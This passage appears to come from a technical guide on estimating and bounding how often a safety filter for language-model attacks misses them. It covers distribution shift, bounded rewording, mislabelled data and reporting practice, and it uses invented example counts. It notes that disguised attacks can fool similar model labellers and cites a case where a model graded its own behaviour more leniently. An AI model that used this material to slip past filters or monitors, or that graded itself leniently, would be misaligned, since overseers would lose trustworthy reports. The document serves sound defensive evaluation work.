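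Developers can use this formula for a *sensitivity analysis*, choosing several plausible mixes and reporting the miss rate for each. They might base the mixes on recent incidents or on what happened when another filter blocked a popular method. The calculation assumes that the filter's miss rate for each family stays the same.

### Bounding a shift without describing it

If developers can't say which attacks will become more common, they can still calculate an upper bound on how much the miss rate could rise by assuming how much the distribution of attacks changes. Let $P$ be the distribution that the validation data came from and $Q$ the distribution in deployment. Two measures of the difference between them are useful.

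The *total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of attacks:

$$d = \sup_A |Q(A) - P(A)|.$$

The missed attacks are one such set. If $A$ is the set of attacks that score below the threshold, then $P(A)$ is the old miss rate and $Q(A)$ the new one, so

$$M_{\text{dep}} \le M_{\text{val}} + d.$$

The other measure is the smallest number $\Gamma$ for which no attack becomes more than $\Gamma$ times as likely. If $q(x) \le \Gamma p(x)$ for every attack $x$, where $p$ and $q$ are the old and new probabilities, adding these up over the missed attacks gives

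$$M_{\text{dep}} = \sum_{x \in A} q(x) \le \Gamma \sum_{x \in A} p(x) = \Gamma M_{\text{val}}.$$

For continuous distributions, an integral replaces the sum. The table shows both bounds for true validation miss rates of 5% and 9.3%, where 9.3% is the upper end of the t interval for families.

| Assumed change | Highest new rate, starting from 5% | Highest new rate, starting from 9.3% |
|---|---|---|
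| $d = 0.02$ | 7.0% | 11.3% |
| $d = 0.10$ | 15.0% | 19.3% |
| $\Gamma = 1.5$ | 7.5% | 14.0% |
| $\Gamma = 2$ | 10.0% | 18.6% |

Tightening either bound requires further information. A distance of 0.10 raises the miss rate by the full 10 points if a tenth of all attacks change from ones the filter catches to ones it misses.

Most changes do less harm than these bounds allow. For example, when family J's share rises from 10% to 50%, $d$ is 0.4 and $\Gamma$ is 5. The first bound then allows a miss rate of 45% and the second 25%, but the actual rate is 11.7%.

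When a new family of attacks appears, $d$ is more useful than $\Gamma$, which becomes infinite because the family's old probability was zero. If the new family makes up 3% of attacks and the old ones keep their relative shares, $d$ is only 0.03, so the miss rate rises by at most 3 points. For a broad change among known attacks, $\Gamma$ is often more useful. If no attack becomes more than 1.5 times as likely, the miss rate can't rise above 7.5%, although $d$ could be as high as one third.

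*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues, 2023) extends the total variation bound from misses to any loss with a fixed range. Its method sets thresholds on data that change over time by giving more weight to recent examples. In one experiment, each example had 1% less weight than the one after it. The total weight replaces $n$ in the conformal rule, and in this experiment it is at most 99, however many old examples there are. The guaranteed limit on the average loss still rises by an amount that depends on total variation distances, which Farinhas and colleagues acknowledge are typically unknown.

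$d$ and $\Gamma$ can't be estimated from the validation data, because all of that data comes from $P$. The 600 attacks are compatible with any future $Q$, including one in which every attack gets through. They can also miss parts of $P$. If the 600 attacks were independent, a family that makes up 0.1% of attacks would be missing from 55% of such samples. If that family later grew to 10% of attacks, $\Gamma$ would be at least 100.

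Examples from deployment are mainly useful for showing that a shift is large. The true difference between the old and new score distributions, which the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic estimates, can't exceed $d$. A large difference therefore proves that $d$ is large, but $d$ can also be large when the difference is small, because the scores don't reflect every change. Comparing the texts directly doesn't solve this, because two samples of long prompts rarely share an exact prompt and therefore look completely different even if they come from the same source.

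Both measures also exaggerate the effect of harmless rewording. If attackers change one word in every prompt, $d$ can be 1 although the filter's scores barely move. A limit on the change in score is more useful here. If rewording can lower a score by at most $\eta$, a reworded attack can get past a threshold $\tau$ only if its original scored below $\tau + \eta$. The new miss rate is then at most $P(s < \tau + \eta \mid \text{attack})$, which the developers can estimate from validation data, though they still have to justify $\eta$. *What Can Be Enforced?* likewise adds a robustness margin for attackers who can change what an agent's monitor sees by a bounded amount.

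### Wrong labels

Every interval so far depends on the labels being correct. If 12 of the 30 missed prompts were in fact harmless, the filter correctly allowed them, and its miss rate was 18 in 588, or 3.1%. If instead all 30 were attacks, and the filter also missed 20 attacks that the labellers had wrongly called benign and left out, the rate was 50 in 620, or 8.1%.

The second error is especially likely if the labeller and the filter are similar language models, because a disguise that fools one may fool the other. Suppose the labeller recognises a share $r_m$ of the attacks that the filter misses and a share $r_c$ of those it catches, and never mislabels a benign prompt. The measured rate then tends towards a value $M_{\text{obs}}$ that satisfies

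$$\frac{M_{\text{obs}}}{1-M_{\text{obs}}} = \frac{M}{1-M}\cdot\frac{r_m}{r_c}.$$

If the labeller recognises the same share of missed attacks as of caught ones, its errors shrink the sample but don't bias the measured miss rate. If it recognises 98% of caught attacks but only 60% of missed ones, a measured miss rate of 5% corresponds to a true rate of 7.9%.

Some tests count a miss only when a grader judges the model's answer harmful. If the grader overlooks a share $\beta$ of the harmful answers, the measured rate is $1-\beta$ times the true one. With $\beta = 25\%$, the 30 recorded misses would correspond to about 40 real ones, or 6.7% of the 600 attacks. For families A and B, which had no recorded misses, dividing by $1-\beta$ would leave the estimate at zero but raise the one-sided 95% upper limit from 4.9% to 6.5%.

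Bhatti and Vaddina warn that their zero counts are the most vulnerable to this error, because nobody measured how many harms their graders missed. In one of their datasets, a model graded its own behaviour and that of four other models. It recorded successful attacks in 26% of its own cases and 58% of the others'. The model may have been safer than the others or more lenient with itself, and the data don't show which.

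When some labels are wrong, adding more attacks labelled by the same labeller would narrow the interval around the wrong miss rate. Rabanser and Papernot recommend additional or repeated labelling for noisy labels. To find missed attacks that were mislabelled, the developers would have people relabel a random sample of the prompts the filter allowed, including those marked benign.

### What to report with a limit

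The developers in the example could report a miss rate of 5% with a 95% interval of either 3.4% to 7.1% or 0.7% to 9.3%. Readers need the information in this table to interpret either interval.

| Item | Report for the invented data |
|---|---|
| Data source | 600 fresh attacks, with their collection dates, the definition of each family, and who labelled them |
| Selection procedure | The developers fixed the policy before testing and did not change it afterwards |
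| Counts by family | 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 6 and 12 misses, each out of 60 |
| Confidence level | 95%, two-sided |
| Unit of resampling | The family, which gives 0.7% to 9.3% |
| Assumed shift | None for that interval; 14.0% instead of 9.3% at the upper end if $\Gamma$ is 1.5 |

These data don't confirm a 5% limit under either interval. They would support a 10% limit, but only up to a $\Gamma$ of 1.07 if the family is the unit, or about 1.4 if attacks are treated as independent. The choice of unit therefore also determines how much shift the developers can claim to tolerate.

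Miller recommends reporting the number of groups beside the number of questions, and Bhatti and Vaddina recommend publishing each result with its group. A reader who has the ten counts can recalculate the interval for another unit or the miss rate for another mix, whereas "30 misses in 600" is only enough to calculate the interval that treats every attack as independent.
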